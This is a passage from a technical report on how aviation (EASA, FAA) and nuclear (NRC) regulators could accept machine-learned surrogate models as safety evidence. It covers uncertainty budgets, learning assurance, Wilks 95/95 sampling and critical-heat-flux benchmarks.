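U = √(U_num² + U_input² + U_exp² + U_surr²)

U_num comes from the mesh, U_input from imprecisely known inputs to the simulation, U_exp from the wind tunnel and U_surr from the network. To estimate U_surr, Kirsch and colleagues trained and ran the network 100 times and took the gap between the average and the highest prediction at each angle. They did not estimate U_input.

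Suppose the terms for lift are 0.010 for the mesh, 0.004 for the wind tunnel and 0.003 for the network. Then U is about 0.011. If the network's prediction differs from the measurement by 0.030, the error in the model itself lies between 0.019 and 0.041. This range excludes zero, so something in the physics or the training is wrong, and averaging more runs of the network will not fix it.

In the study, most errors were distinguishable from zero in this way, and the stated uncertainty did not cover much of the wind-tunnel data. Kirsch and colleagues suggest including U_input, which would have widened the stated uncertainty, and also correcting the surrogate for its known bias. Including U_input is closer to EASA's advice on flight loads, because it may reveal which input is causing the error.

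One encouraging result was that the network interpolated well between Reynolds numbers. The team ran simulations at 2, 6 and 8.95 million, and the network's predictions at 4 million were about as accurate as at those three. But the test used one of the simplest and best-measured shapes in aerodynamics, and two inputs instead of eight. Uncertainty was higher at the edges of the data, and Kirsch and colleagues left predictions outside the training range for future work.

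### Learning assurance

If a manufacturer offered EASA a network like these, the closest thing to a rulebook would be the agency's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 covers AI that assists people, and Level 2 covers AI that works in a team with them. EASA wrote the paper to prepare applicants for future requirements and does not regard it as definitive guidance.

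Its central idea is learning assurance, which requires the developer to show that it has found and corrected errors in the training process, and that the model meets its requirements and handles inputs it did not see in training. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why older methods don't suffice. Developers of conventional aviation software trace the code to written requirements and run tests until they have exercised all of it. A neural network's weights don't correspond to particular requirements, and a single test can exercise every neuron.

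Much of learning assurance would work well for predictions used as evidence. The developer has to document where the data came from and show that they are accurate and cover the intended conditions. It also has to choose and justify performance measures and test the model on independent data. Objective LM-04 calls for a quantified limit on how much worse the model may perform on new inputs. These steps would partly replace code verification, which a purely learned model cannot undergo in the usual form.

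Other objectives make sense only for software on an aircraft. EASA wants proof that a model behaves the same after its developer converts it to run on the aircraft's computer, but a load model can stay on the workstation where engineers trained it. The agency also wants recordings for accident investigators and explanations that a pilot can use in flight. A load model's explanations are for the regulator's engineer, who has weeks to study them.

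The grading by risk fits worst. Aviation developers assign each item of software a level according to the harm its failure could do, with A as the most severe. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B. A load model has no such level because it isn't installed on an aircraft. If a regulator assigned it a level based on the worst consequence of a wrong prediction, a model used to prove the strength of a wing would probably be placed in A or B and excluded, even if a full-scale test followed. If the regulator treated it as ordinary office software, it would face no restriction. The helicopter guidelines from the RoCS project offer a better basis, since they grade a simulation by how much the certification decision relies on it.

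Failure-rate targets do not transfer to a learned aerodynamic model either. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts from the acceptable rate of failures per flight hour and derives how accurate an onboard camera system must be at spotting "No Entry" signs on an airfield. The resulting target for the learned component is two failures per 10,000 flights. A per-flight rate works here because the system meets new signs on every flight and misses only some of them. A wrong load prediction has no such rate, because it affects every flight of every aircraft of that type.

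Learning assurance also leaves a gap when the training data come from a simulation. A person can look at a photograph and confirm that it shows a "No Entry" sign, but the correct answers in ZHAW's training data were outputs of DUST, and careful records of those data would not show that DUST ignores flow separation. A manufacturer would therefore need both learning assurance for the network and conventional validation for the simulation.

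Pedrazzini and colleagues tried to apply the concept paper to their own model. They also examined EASA's accepted methods for showing that vertical take-off aircraft are free of dangerous vibrations such as flutter, and summed up the provisions for a learned model as "Everything is gap!" Their proposal combines a set of documents on how the developer built the model with a list of tests that the finished model must pass. They added the tests because, in their view, the concept paper and the general AI standards help to build "trustworthy processes, but not the products".

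### From guidance to regulation

EASA is now turning the concept paper into regulation. It published the first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). Comments closed in March 2026, and by September EASA had not published its responses. In June 2026, the agency also issued a new version of the concept paper that adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation.

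A second proposal, still to come in September 2026, will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation, and it matters more for evidence. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference for the work, lists the regulation on initial airworthiness among those the agency intends to amend, along with the related certification specifications and means of compliance. Rules for learned models in compliance analyses would belong in those documents. The terms of reference do not commit EASA to writing such rules, and the four aircraft use cases in the 2024 concept paper are all onboard functions, such as automatic taxiing and landing guidance.

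Industry has been preparing its own standard, which EUROCAE calls ED-324 and SAE International calls ARP6983. It describes how to develop a learned component, from data management through training to integration with the aircraft's other systems. When Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote their paper, the committee had scheduled the first release for mid-2026. That release would cover only levels C and D, because the committee's members could not agree on guidance for A and B. Like the concept paper, the standard concerns learned components inside a system.

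### The FAA's approach

The FAA has moved more slowly towards general rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that, in its 2024 roadmap for AI safety, the agency prefers to work within existing processes, start with low-risk uses and settle new questions case by case. At the time of their paper, the FAA had not prescribed detailed certification rules for AI.

Its leading case involved a surrogate, but one that was part of the product. Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, replaced a slower algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots with a compact neural network. The function is rated level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network and its operating conditions, the training data and process, and test results. Collins and the FAA then agreed on a means of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an issue paper, its usual document for novel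 certification questions.

The FAA has also objected that ED-324 concentrates on the development process and not enough on the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for six properties of the model and then show that the deployed system meets them:

- precision, meaning how closely outputs agree with the expected values
- behaviour inside and outside the intended operating conditions
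- expected error in use
- statistical confidence in the output
- sensitivity to small changes in the input
- completeness of the data across the valid range of inputs

The FAA wrote this list for onboard systems, but it suits evidence better than most of EASA's objectives do, because nearly all of it applies to a load model without changes. It also fits the agency's practice of approving data rather than techniques. The weak point is precision. The expected values come from the developer's own data, so ZHAW's network could score well on precision without any measurements from a real propeller.

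Both agencies intend to start with models that stop learning before approval. ZHAW, by contrast, describes its simulation as a digital twin with no final version, updated with new data throughout the aircraft's life. A manufacturer that wanted certification credit for such a model would have to freeze one version for the regulator to assess. If it retrained the model later, it would need to repeat the tests before relying on the new predictions.

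## Computer codes for reactor accidents

Reactor licensing has long relied on calculation. Aviation practice is to load the first design of its kind until it breaks, but reactor regulators cannot break the main coolant pipe of a full-size reactor to see whether the fuel survives. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and its predecessor have spent more than fifty years working out what makes such a calculation acceptable.

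In a pressurised water reactor, water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure carries heat away from the fuel. In what engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident, that water escapes. If a large pipe breaks, most of it flashes to steam and is gone in well under a minute. The chain reaction stops, but radioactive products in the fuel keep giving off heat, about 6% of full power at first and still more than 1% an hour later. Emergency pumps must get new water to the core before the cladding, the thin zirconium-alloy tubes that hold the fuel, gets too hot.

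The American rule, 10 CFR 50.46 (eCFR, *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*), requires a plant's owner to calculate how well the emergency system would cool the core after breaks of different sizes and in different places. The calculated cladding temperature may not exceed 2,200°F (1,204°C). Around that temperature, the cladding's zirconium reacts quickly with steam, which releases more heat, produces hydrogen and leaves the metal brittle. The rule also limits oxidation to 17% of the cladding's thickness, limits how much hydrogen may form, and requires the core to keep a shape that water can still cool.

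### Prescribed pessimism

When the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, adopted the rule in 1974, engineers poorly understood how steam and water would move through a broken reactor. To compensate, the Commission prescribed assumptions that raise the calculated temperature. These are in Appendix K to the same regulations, which contains about 40 required or acceptable features, according to NRC staff who later reviewed its treatment of decay heat.

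Under eCFR's *Appendix K to Part 50*, engineers must assume that the reactor has been running continuously at 1.02 times its licensed power, to allow for measurement error. They must then multiply the heat from fission products given in a draft 1971 industry standard by 1.2. Together, these two factors make this heat about 22% higher than the standard gives for a reactor at its licensed power (1.02 × 1.2 = 1.224). Engineers must also assume that emergency water injected early in the accident is lost through the break.

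The result is very probably too high, but the method doesn't estimate by how much. Prescribed assumptions also go out of date. NRC's *Emergency Core Cooling System Evaluation Models* (2000) let owners use a power margin smaller than 2% if they could justify it, because some plants could by then measure their power more accurately.

This kind of pessimism would be awkward to apply to a neural network. An engineer can raise decay heat by 22% only if it is one of the network's inputs, and even then the higher value may lie outside the training data.

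### Realistic calculation since 1988

In September 1988 the NRC amended the rule to allow realistic models, which engineers call best-estimate models. An owner that uses one must compare it with experiments, estimate the uncertainty in its results and show "a high level of probability" that the accident would stay within the limits. The NRC accepts a probability of 95% in its guide to realistic calculations. Owners can still use Appendix K instead.

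NRC staff had argued for the change by asking the commissioners whether the rule should reflect research results. In the final rule, the NRC explained that considerable research since the original rule had greatly improved its understanding of these accidents. The experiments had shown that real cladding temperatures would be much lower than those calculated with Appendix K.

Much of that evidence came from scaled-down equipment. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility in Idaho was a working reactor that produced 50 megawatts of heat, compared with about 3,000 for a commercial one. Its operators drained its coolant through simulated pipe breaks. Other rigs used electrically heated rods in place of fuel, often to study a single process such as water rising through a hot core.

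Scaling introduces its own errors. If every length in a reactor is halved, the ratio of metal surface to water volume doubles, so the walls of the small version heat the water too much. Designers of test rigs can correct some of these ratios, but usually by making others worse. In the 1980s, German engineers therefore built a full-size copy of part of a reactor vessel at Mannheim, with steam from a nearby power station instead of a nuclear core. In small rigs, steam rushing towards the break had tended to carry the emergency water away with it. At full size, much of the water went down the side of the vessel farthest from the break and reached the bottom sooner than extrapolation from the small rigs had predicted. The error was in the safe direction, but the engineers found it only because they tested that part at full size.

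Regulators stopped requiring pessimistic assumptions in 1988 only after about two decades of experiments, at several scales, had shown how much the codes' predictions differed from measurements. A developer with a more accurate code but no such experiments would have had much less evidence to offer.

### Regulatory Guide 1.203

The NRC (2006) announced broader guidance for accident codes in Regulatory Guide 1.203, along with a review plan for its staff. The guide covers other accidents and disturbances as well as broken pipes. It applies to the whole "evaluation model", which includes the computer programs, their inputs and the procedure for using them. The staff accept the method described in the guide, but developers may propose another.

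The developer begins by setting requirements, which specify the plant and accident the model is for and the outputs, such as peak cladding temperature, that will be used to judge whether the plant is safe. This is close to what medical regulators call context of use.

Specialists then list the physical phenomena in each phase of the accident and rank them by their effect on those outputs. In the first seconds after a large break, the heat already stored in the fuel pellets matters a lot. Later, decay heat and the cooling of the rods by rising water matter more. Developers use the ranking to decide where to focus their effort, but it depends on the specialists' judgement, and nobody will design an experiment for a phenomenon they leave out.

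The developer next has to assemble an assessment database of tests on single processes and reduced-scale tests on whole systems. This involves analysing how the scale of each test distorts its results, estimating measurement errors and commissioning new experiments where the existing ones leave a gap. The ranking determines which data are needed, whereas machine-learning projects often start with whatever data exist. The beam records in the earlier example would have failed at this stage, because no test separated the effect of span from that of depth.

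The developer builds the code, or adapts an old one, only after that. A reactor code solves equations for the mass, momentum and energy of the steam and water. It also needs fitted formulas, called closure relations, for processes too small in scale for those equations to capture, such as heat passing from a fuel rod to a mixture of steam and droplets. These formulas are the obvious place to use a neural network. The NRC has a separate framework for judging formulas that predict when boiling will no longer cool the fuel.

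In the last stage, the developer decides whether the model is adequate. The developer examines the origin, accuracy and full-scale validity of each closure relation, then compares the complete code with tests on whole systems. Both checks are necessary because accurate closure relations can give wrong results when combined, and errors in inaccurate ones can cancel out. If the model is inadequate, the developer returns to the earlier stage that caused the problem. The guide allows less work for a small change to an established model than for a new model.

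The NRC's review plan applies to any type of application, from an amendment for an old plant to the certification of a new design. The agency recommends that applicants use evaluation models it has already approved. The FAA, by contrast, approves data and keeps no list of approved techniques. A nuclear developer therefore has more to gain from a successful review, because it can reuse the approved method within the limits of the approval.

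### Why 59 runs are enough

A realistic model still has uncertain inputs. The decay heat might be 3% above its expected value, a pump might deliver slightly less water than specified, and the heat transfer in the core might differ from the fitted formula. Engineers assign each input a probability distribution, draw a random value from each distribution and run the code. They repeat this many times with new draws, and each run gives a different peak temperature.

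Let T₉₅ be the temperature that 95% of all possible runs would stay below. Nobody knows its value, but any single random run has a 0.95 chance of landing below it. If the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them land below it is

0.95 × 0.95 × … × 0.95 = 0.95ⁿ

If they don't all land below it, the highest run is at or above T₉₅. The chance of that is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

For n = 58 this is 0.949, and for n = 59 it is 0.9515, so 59 is the smallest number of runs whose highest result bounds 95% of outcomes with at least 95% confidence. Engineers call this standard the 95/95 criterion and name the method after Samuel Wilks, the statistician who worked out the mathematics in the 1940s.

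The argument does not depend on the number of uncertain inputs or on the shape of the temperature distribution. This made it attractive for codes that took hours or days per run, since testing every combination of high and low values for 30 inputs would take more than a billion runs.

The highest of 59 results is a rough estimate, though, and another 59 runs would give a different one. An owner that finds it uncomfortably high can decide in advance to do 93 runs and use the second-highest result, which also satisfies the 95/95 criterion and usually varies less. The number has to be fixed beforehand. Suppose an owner did ten separate sets of 59 runs and reported only the set with the lowest maximum. Each set has a 4.85% chance of missing T₉₅, so the chance that at least one of the ten does is

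1 − 0.9515¹⁰ ≈ 0.39

The reported figure would look like a 95% bound but could easily be wrong, and a reviewer who saw only the final 59 runs could not tell.

The same argument covers the rule's limits on oxidation and hydrogen if a run counts as a pass only when it meets all the numerical limits. If all 59 runs pass, the owner can conclude with 95% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would pass.

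### Errors that all the runs share

The 59 runs are a sample of the code's predictions, so the confidence figure doesn't measure the code's accuracy. Suppose the highest result is 2,050°F, which is 150°F below the limit. If the code leaves out an effect that would make a real reactor 200°F hotter, the corrected figure is 2,250°F, which is above the limit. More runs would not fix this, because every run would contain the same error.

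Engineers can include some model errors in the sampling. If a heat-transfer formula has been 20% too high or too low in experiments, they can multiply it by a random factor with that spread in each run. This works for measured errors, provided the experiments resemble the accident, but it can't account for an effect missing from the code or a formula whose error changes at full reactor size. The calculation also depends on the input distributions being right. If engineers have made the range for decay heat too narrow, the 59 runs will also give too narrow a range of results.

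Engineers could run a learned surrogate of the accident code a million times and estimate T₉₅ with almost no sampling error, but the estimate would include the surrogate's errors as well as the code's. Fifty-nine runs of a well-tested code may therefore be better evidence than a million runs of a surrogate that nobody has compared with experiments.

The limit itself can also be wrong. *Review of ECCS acceptance criteria and experimental basis* (2026) traces the temperature and oxidation limits to regulators' aim of keeping the core in a shape that water could cool. The limits were stand-ins for that aim. The NRC proposed new criteria in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) after research had found further ways for cladding to become brittle, including by absorbing hydrogen over years of normal operation. The old limits were still in the rule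 in July 2026. A calculation can therefore satisfy the 95/95 criterion for a limit that is based on incomplete experiments.

Mark Edward Leyse petitioned the NRC to change the limits, arguing that experiments on bundles of fuel rods showed that parts of the criteria and models were not cautious enough. The NRC rejected his petitions in *Calculated Maximum Fuel Element Cladding Temperature*. In 2022 Ralph Meyer petitioned the agency to eliminate the temperature and oxidation limits, according to an NRC notice.

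### Evidence for new kinds of reactor

The experiments behind the 1988 rule covered conventional reactors cooled by ordinary water. A reactor cooled by molten salt or helium, or one that relies on gravity instead of pumps, may have almost no comparable experimental record. The central provision for these designs is 10 CFR 50.43(e), in eCFR's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*. The NRC (2006) discussed testing requirements for advanced reactors when it proposed revising its licensing rules.

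Under the provision, applicants can either test a prototype plant over a sufficient range of normal and accident conditions or demonstrate each safety feature through analysis, test programmes, experience or a combination of these. With the second option, they must also show in the same way that the features work acceptably together, and have enough data on the features to assess the analytical tools used in the safety analysis.

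Because data are required, an applicant that relies on "analysis" can use a calculation to show that a passive cooling system works, but it also needs measurements to show that the calculation can be trusted for that system. Westinghouse did this in the 1990s for the AP600, a reactor designed to cool itself by natural circulation after an accident. Researchers at Oregon State University tested a quarter-height model of its cooling systems, and the measurements were used to check the accident codes.

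This wording does not exclude a learned model, but an applicant offering one would need separate accident data for training and for checking, and so might need more experiments than a physics-based model would require.

### Changes since 2025

On 23 May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directed the NRC to revise its regulations and guidance wholesale and to license reactors faster. The order also calls for a faster route for designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of War has already tested and shown to work safely. The NRC would look only at risks from the new use and would not revisit those that the other department has addressed.

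The NRC's April 2026 proposal would have made such an authorisation, together with successful testing, a third option in 50.43(e) (NRC, 2026). The final rule, which the agency announced in October, is more demanding. It puts the new route in a separate paragraph, 50.43(f), and requires applicants to identify how the earlier authorisation satisfies NRC regulations, including 50.43(e). Applicants must also identify differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). The NRC then issued voluntary guidance on how its requirements apply in certain areas, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026).

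Measurements from a demonstration reactor are better evidence than almost any calculation, so the new route could improve the data available for checking codes. But applicants may also submit analyses from the other departments along with test results. If one of those analyses relied on a learned model, it would matter a great deal how thorough the original review was, because the order discourages the NRC from repeating that review.

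Independent review is also becoming narrower. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside experts established by law, will concentrate on novel and safety-significant issues under a rule described in Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The first use of a neural network in an accident analysis would presumably count as novel, but later uses might not, even if they served quite different purposes.

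The proposal with the most direct consequences for models is part of a package of 17 measures that the NRC issued on 1 July 2026, Power Magazine reported. An owner that wants to change a method in its plant's safety analysis generally needs NRC approval, unless the results stay conservative or essentially the same, or the agency has already approved the new method for that purpose. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the NRC proposes a new section, 10 CFR 50.221, that would let it approve an owner's programme for verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. The owner could then change methods covered by the programme without seeking approval each time, as long as the new method met the programme's criteria.

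The NRC argues that the present rule discourages owners from adopting better models, because they need a licence amendment to use them. It also argues that owners of new types of reactor will start with little data and should be able to update their methods as they collect more. Under the proposal, the agency would have to approve the programme for each evaluation method, because it concluded that one generic process would not suit such different reactors and models. The amount of checking would have to match the risk from the model.

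The argument about new reactors is the weaker one, because data from years of normal operation can improve a model of normal operation but give little evidence about what happens after a pipe breaks. The NRC also cites the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the most prominent example of a shift from reviewing models to reviewing processes. The comparison is loose, because the FDA's guidance has device makers assess each model's credibility for the question it is meant to answer.

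The NRC, which is working on AI guidance separately, describes the proposed framework as technology-neutral, so an owner could in principle use it for a learned model. The criteria in the approved programme would then replace the review that a person does now. If they required only a small average error on held-back data, a network like the one in the beam example could pass, and the NRC might not see it until an inspector asked for the records.

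## Machine-learned prediction of overheating in reactor fuel

Fuel can also overheat in a reactor with no broken pipe. The nuclear reaction determines how much heat a fuel rod produces, so if the water carries that heat away more slowly, the rod gets hotter and may soften or melt. Operators have to show that this won't happen in normal operation or in foreseeable disturbances, such as a pump stopping. They use formulas fitted to experiments, and researchers have begun to test neural networks as replacements.

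### Why engineers fit formulas to boiling

In a pressurised water reactor, small bubbles form on the hot metal cladding of the fuel rods and break away, and cooler water replaces them, which removes heat very well. But if the heat flux (the heat leaving each square metre of surface per second) rises too far, vapour keeps the water off the cladding and its temperature jumps. Engineers call this threshold the critical heat flux. In a boiling water reactor, the usual danger is that the thin film of water on the rod dries out, which heats the cladding less abruptly.

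Specialists suspect that crowded bubbles block the water, but they don't fully understand the cause, according to *Credibility Assessment Framework for Critical Boiling Transition Models*, a draft guide by NRC staff (Kaizer, Anzalone and colleagues, 2019). Nobody can derive the critical heat flux from basic physics alone. Experimenters measure it by heating a tube or a bundle of rods electrically and slowly raising the power until a sensor records a sudden temperature jump, typically 11 to 28°C in under a second. They then fit a formula to the results. Its main inputs are usually the pressure, the channel diameter, the mass flux (kilograms of water passing through each square metre per second) and the quality, which is roughly the share of the flow that is steam.

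The measurements began in 1949, according to *Benchmark on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Scientific Computing* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2024). The best-known general method is a lookup table that D. Groeneveld and colleagues published in 2007. It covers a wide range of conditions, but its typical error (root mean square) is nearly 39% when engineers apply it to conditions at a single point. Fuel vendors therefore fit their own formulas to tests of their own fuel. The NRC guide lists about 40 industry reports on such formulas, dated from 1970 to 2016.

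Engineers find the margin in a pressurised water reactor by dividing the predicted critical heat flux by the actual heat flux at each point in the core and taking the lowest ratio. If the formula predicts 3 megawatts per square metre and the rod gives off 1.5, the ratio is 2. At a ratio of 1, the formula predicts that the rod is about to overheat.

### The NRC's generic safety case

Kaizer and colleagues wrote their guide, NUREG/KM-0013, as a textbook based on about 40 years of NRC reviews. It sets out a generic safety case that a reviewer can fill in for any model. The top claim is that the model can be trusted, and three claims support it: the experimental data are appropriate, the developer generated the model logically, and the validation is sufficient. The guide divides these into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. It then ranks the possible evidence in levels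 and records which level NRC staff have usually accepted.

The top claim needs a yes-or-no answer because a regulator has to approve or reject the model. The evidence needed depends on how the model will be used. A formula for a student's homework needs much less than one that sets a reactor's limits.

**Data.** The test bundle should closely match the real fuel, especially in its spacers, which are the grids that hold the rods apart and stir the water. According to Kaizer and colleagues, spacer design is arguably the most important input. For pressurised water reactors, laboratories normally test a bundle of 5×5 or 6×6 rods because a full assembly would need too much power. The guide treats bundles of 4×4 or smaller as inadequate because the unheated wall around them affects the inner channels too much.

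The guide sets few requirements for a model's form. The model should include the inputs known to matter, and its developer should explain how they chose the equation and its constants. But Kaizer and colleagues write that someone could guess both, and that there would be "no reason to disallow the use of that model" if it behaved sensibly, passed validation and had a known uncertainty. A neural network could therefore qualify without a physical derivation.

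Most of the burden falls on validation. Staff have most often accepted developers holding back 20% or 30% of the data for checking. The data also have to cover the conditions in which the model will be used. Programs usually define the permitted range as a box, with a minimum and maximum for each input, but the data fill only part of it. An engineer quoted in the guide described the region where a model is meant to work as a "hyper-jelly bean". Some corners of the box may be far from any measurement, and the program will not flag them.

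NRC staff usually accept plots of each input against every other, which means 10 plots for five inputs. A plot of span against depth would have shown the problem in the beam example, because all the beams would have fallen on a single line. But plots of two inputs can't show a gap that appears only when three inputs vary together. Kaizer and colleagues knew of no method that checks all the inputs at once.

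A good average can also hide a pocket of conditions in which the model predicts too high a critical heat flux, which is the unsafe direction. Recent NRC reviews have searched for such pockets in three dimensions and found several, which led to more analysis or testing. Reviewers can't keep dividing the data indefinitely, though. With 14 tests at the usual 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is

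1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

even if nothing is wrong.

### Turning errors into a limit

Once the errors are known, engineers use them to set the lowest permitted ratio of predicted critical heat flux to actual heat flux. For each test, they divide the measured critical heat flux by the predicted one. If those ratios follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s, then

limit = 1 / (m − k s)

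where k comes from statistical tables and depends on the number of tests. It is chosen to meet the 95/95 criterion.

Suppose a formula is right on average (m = 1), s is 0.08 and there are 200 tests. Then k is about 1.84, and the limit is 1 / 0.853 = 1.17, which engineers would round up to 1.18. If a better model halved s to 0.04, the limit would fall to 1.08. With the water conditions unchanged, the hottest rod could then give off about 9% more heat. This makes a more accurate model commercially attractive, but it also means that a mistaken estimate of the model's accuracy would be dangerous.

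A formula for a pressurised water reactor takes its inputs from a larger program that calculates the flow between the rods. The limit applies only to the combination of formula and program that was tested. If the operator changes the program or some of its settings, the developer has to repeat the comparison with experiments.

### The OECD benchmark

In November 2023 the Nuclear Energy Agency of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) began a public comparison of learned models of critical heat flux. Jean-Marie Le Corre of the fuel vendor Westinghouse led the comparison. Entrants trained their models on 24,579 measurements, drawn from 59 sources, that the NRC had released in 2019. All the measurements came from evenly heated vertical tubes with no rods or spacers inside.

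The organisers warned entrants about a trap in these data. All the heat that enters the tube warms or boils the water, so

q = G D (h_out − h_in) / (4 L)

where q is the heat flux, G the mass flux, D the diameter, L the heated length, and h_out and h_in the energy per kilogram of water at the outlet and inlet. In the first measurement in the file, G is 77.5, D is 0.004 metres, L is 0.396 metres and the water gains about 2,213 kilojoules per kilogram. The equation gives 433 kilowatts per square metre, and the recorded critical heat flux is 442. A network that received all these inputs could reproduce the answer by arithmetic and learn nothing about when boiling fails. Le Corre and colleagues therefore told entrants who used the outlet quality to leave out at least one of the other quantities.

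They also warned that correlation is not causation. Critical heat flux varies with heated length in the database, but there is no good physical reason for this in long, narrow tubes. Nearly all the entrants used heated length as an input anyway.

*Critical Heat Flux (CHF) Benchmark Exercise* (Le Corre, Delipei and colleagues, 2025) reports on 48 models from 31 institutions. Participants included the NRC, the French nuclear regulator and Westinghouse's competitor Framatome. The organisers compared the entries with two reference models, the lookup table and a neural network from Westinghouse and Uppsala University. About two-thirds of the entries were neural networks. Most of the rest were tree-based models, which sort cases with a series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Most models had more adjustable numbers than there were training points.

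The organisers then tested the models on 560 measurements that the entrants had not seen. About 250 of these were outside the range of the training data because they were taken in wider tubes or at higher mass flux.

| Test data | Measurements | Errors of the best models |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | 24,579 | 3 to 5 times lower than the lookup table's |
| Blind, inside the range | about 310 | 2 to 3 times lower |
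| Blind, diameter above 16 mm | 219 | up to 2 times lower |
| Blind, mass flux above 8,000 kg/m²/s | 34 | no comparison possible with the table |

This is strong evidence that learned models can beat the table inside the range. The blind test matters because the models' advantage was smaller there than on the public data, which entrants had used for training. Accuracy fell considerably outside the range, as the organisers had expected, and neural networks lost more accuracy than tree-based models in wide tubes.

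The better result for tree-based models needs some caution. These models give each group of cases a fixed value, so their predictions stop changing beyond the edge of the data. This prevents extreme predictions, but the predictions stay accurate only while the true value also changes little, so relying on them much further out would be risky.

The organisers also checked for odd behaviour with ten sets of artificial inputs. In each set, one input took 15 evenly spaced values while the others stayed fixed, so that each model's predictions formed a curve. Most models showed no obvious overfitting, which would appear as wiggles that follow the noise in the data. The models mostly agreed where there were measurements but disagreed widely where there were none, even in gaps inside the overall range. A few gave strangely constant results in the regions without measurements.

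Those gaps limit what a range check can do. The organisers measured extrapolation by finding the smallest convex shape that encloses all the training points and calculating how much it would have to grow to include a new point. This would have flagged the 4-metre beam that was only 10 cm deep, but the shape can still contain regions with no training points. A reviewer could treat disagreement between independently trained models as a warning in those regions, but agreement would be weaker evidence because all the models learned from the same tubes.

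The organisers were still preparing their final report on this phase in September 2025. They planned to issue the specifications for a second phase by the end of that year. The second phase would cover uncertainty estimates, explanations of how the models reach their predictions, and the transfer of models from tubes to more complicated shapes. Rod bundles would come later, and the plans also list "assessment for reactor safety analysis" with a question mark.

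### From tubes to fuel bundles

In a rod bundle, unlike in a tube, water moves sideways between channels, spacers stir it, and neighbouring rods give off different amounts of heat. Furlong, Salko and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of Critical Heat Flux in Rod Bundles*, tested how networks trained on tube data perform in a bundle without retraining. They put the networks into CTF, a program that calculates the flow of water and steam in the channels between fuel rods.

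They compared a pure network, which predicts the critical heat flux directly, with two hybrids. A hybrid starts from an older method and uses a network only to correct it:

prediction = older method + learned correction

One hybrid corrected the lookup table and the other corrected the 1972 Bowring formula. If the lookup table gives 2.0 megawatts per square metre for a tube that reached 2.3, the network trains on the difference of 0.3.

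On 1,216 held-back tube measurements, the pure network and the table hybrid had the same average error, 11.63%. The two models performed very differently when the researchers simulated eight tests of a 5×5 bundle. The averages below are calculated from the size of each error, regardless of sign.

| Method | Average error in the bundle | Tests in which it predicted too high |
|---|---|---|
| W-3 formula, made for bundles | 24.9% | 0 of 8 |
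| Bowring formula | 24.4% | 0 of 8 |
| Lookup table | 21.3% | 0 of 8 |
| Pure network | 14.8% | 0 of 8 |
| Bowring hybrid | 16.8% | 0 of 8 |
| Table hybrid | 6.4% | 6 of 8 |

Furlong and colleagues give the table hybrid's mean error as 1.30%, but positive and negative errors cancel in that figure. The hybrid was still clearly the most accurate method, but it was also the only one to err in the unsafe direction, by as much as 13.5%. A suitable limit on the ratio could allow for such errors, since 1.18 would have covered all eight tests. But engineers would have to derive the limit from bundle tests, because the tube results did not indicate that the two models would behave so differently.

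Eight tests of nearly identical bundles can't establish much. The simulation also depended on a setting for how strongly water mixes between channels, and changing it could alter the predicted critical heat flux by more than 50%. The researchers used a value that earlier work had tuned for this same bundle. They also scored the predictions at the height where the experiment had detected overheating. NRC reviewers prefer to score a model where it predicts the lowest ratio of critical to actual heat flux, because in a reactor nobody knows in advance where overheating will occur.

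A much larger comparison followed in September. *Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Critical Heat Flux Models* (Furlong, de Melo Monteiro and colleagues, 2026) used square bundles from a database of 11,077 measurements. The tube-trained models beat the traditional methods across most bundle shapes and operating conditions. A hybrid based on the lookup table did best overall, with a pure network close behind. Engineers can already use six learned models of this kind in CTF, an established program.

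The comparison also suggests that a hybrid's usefulness depends on the accuracy of the method it corrects. On tubes, hybrids built on the Bowring formula, which had an average error of about 100%, did slightly worse than the pure networks. Hybrids built on the lookup table, which had an average error of 20%, did slightly better. When the base method is poor, the network has to learn a correction as complicated as the original problem.

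Accuracy on tubes was a poor guide to which inputs would work in bundles. An earlier network from the same group had an average error of 2.90% on tubes, but it relied on conditions at the inlet. These largely determine what happens at the outlet of a tube, but in a bundle the water mixes on the way, so the researchers left such models out of the bundle study. The winning hybrid used only conditions at the point of interest. On tubes it had been less accurate than models that also used heated length (an error of 12.7%, compared with 8.3% for the equivalent hybrid), so a developer who chose the model with the best score on held-back tube data would have rejected it.

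A model with an average error of this size can still make very bad individual predictions. In the February study, the pure network's worst tube error was 294%, and the table hybrid's was 333%. An error above 100% must be an overprediction, unless the model predicts a negative heat flux. A reviewer would want to know where these errors occur before accepting any average.

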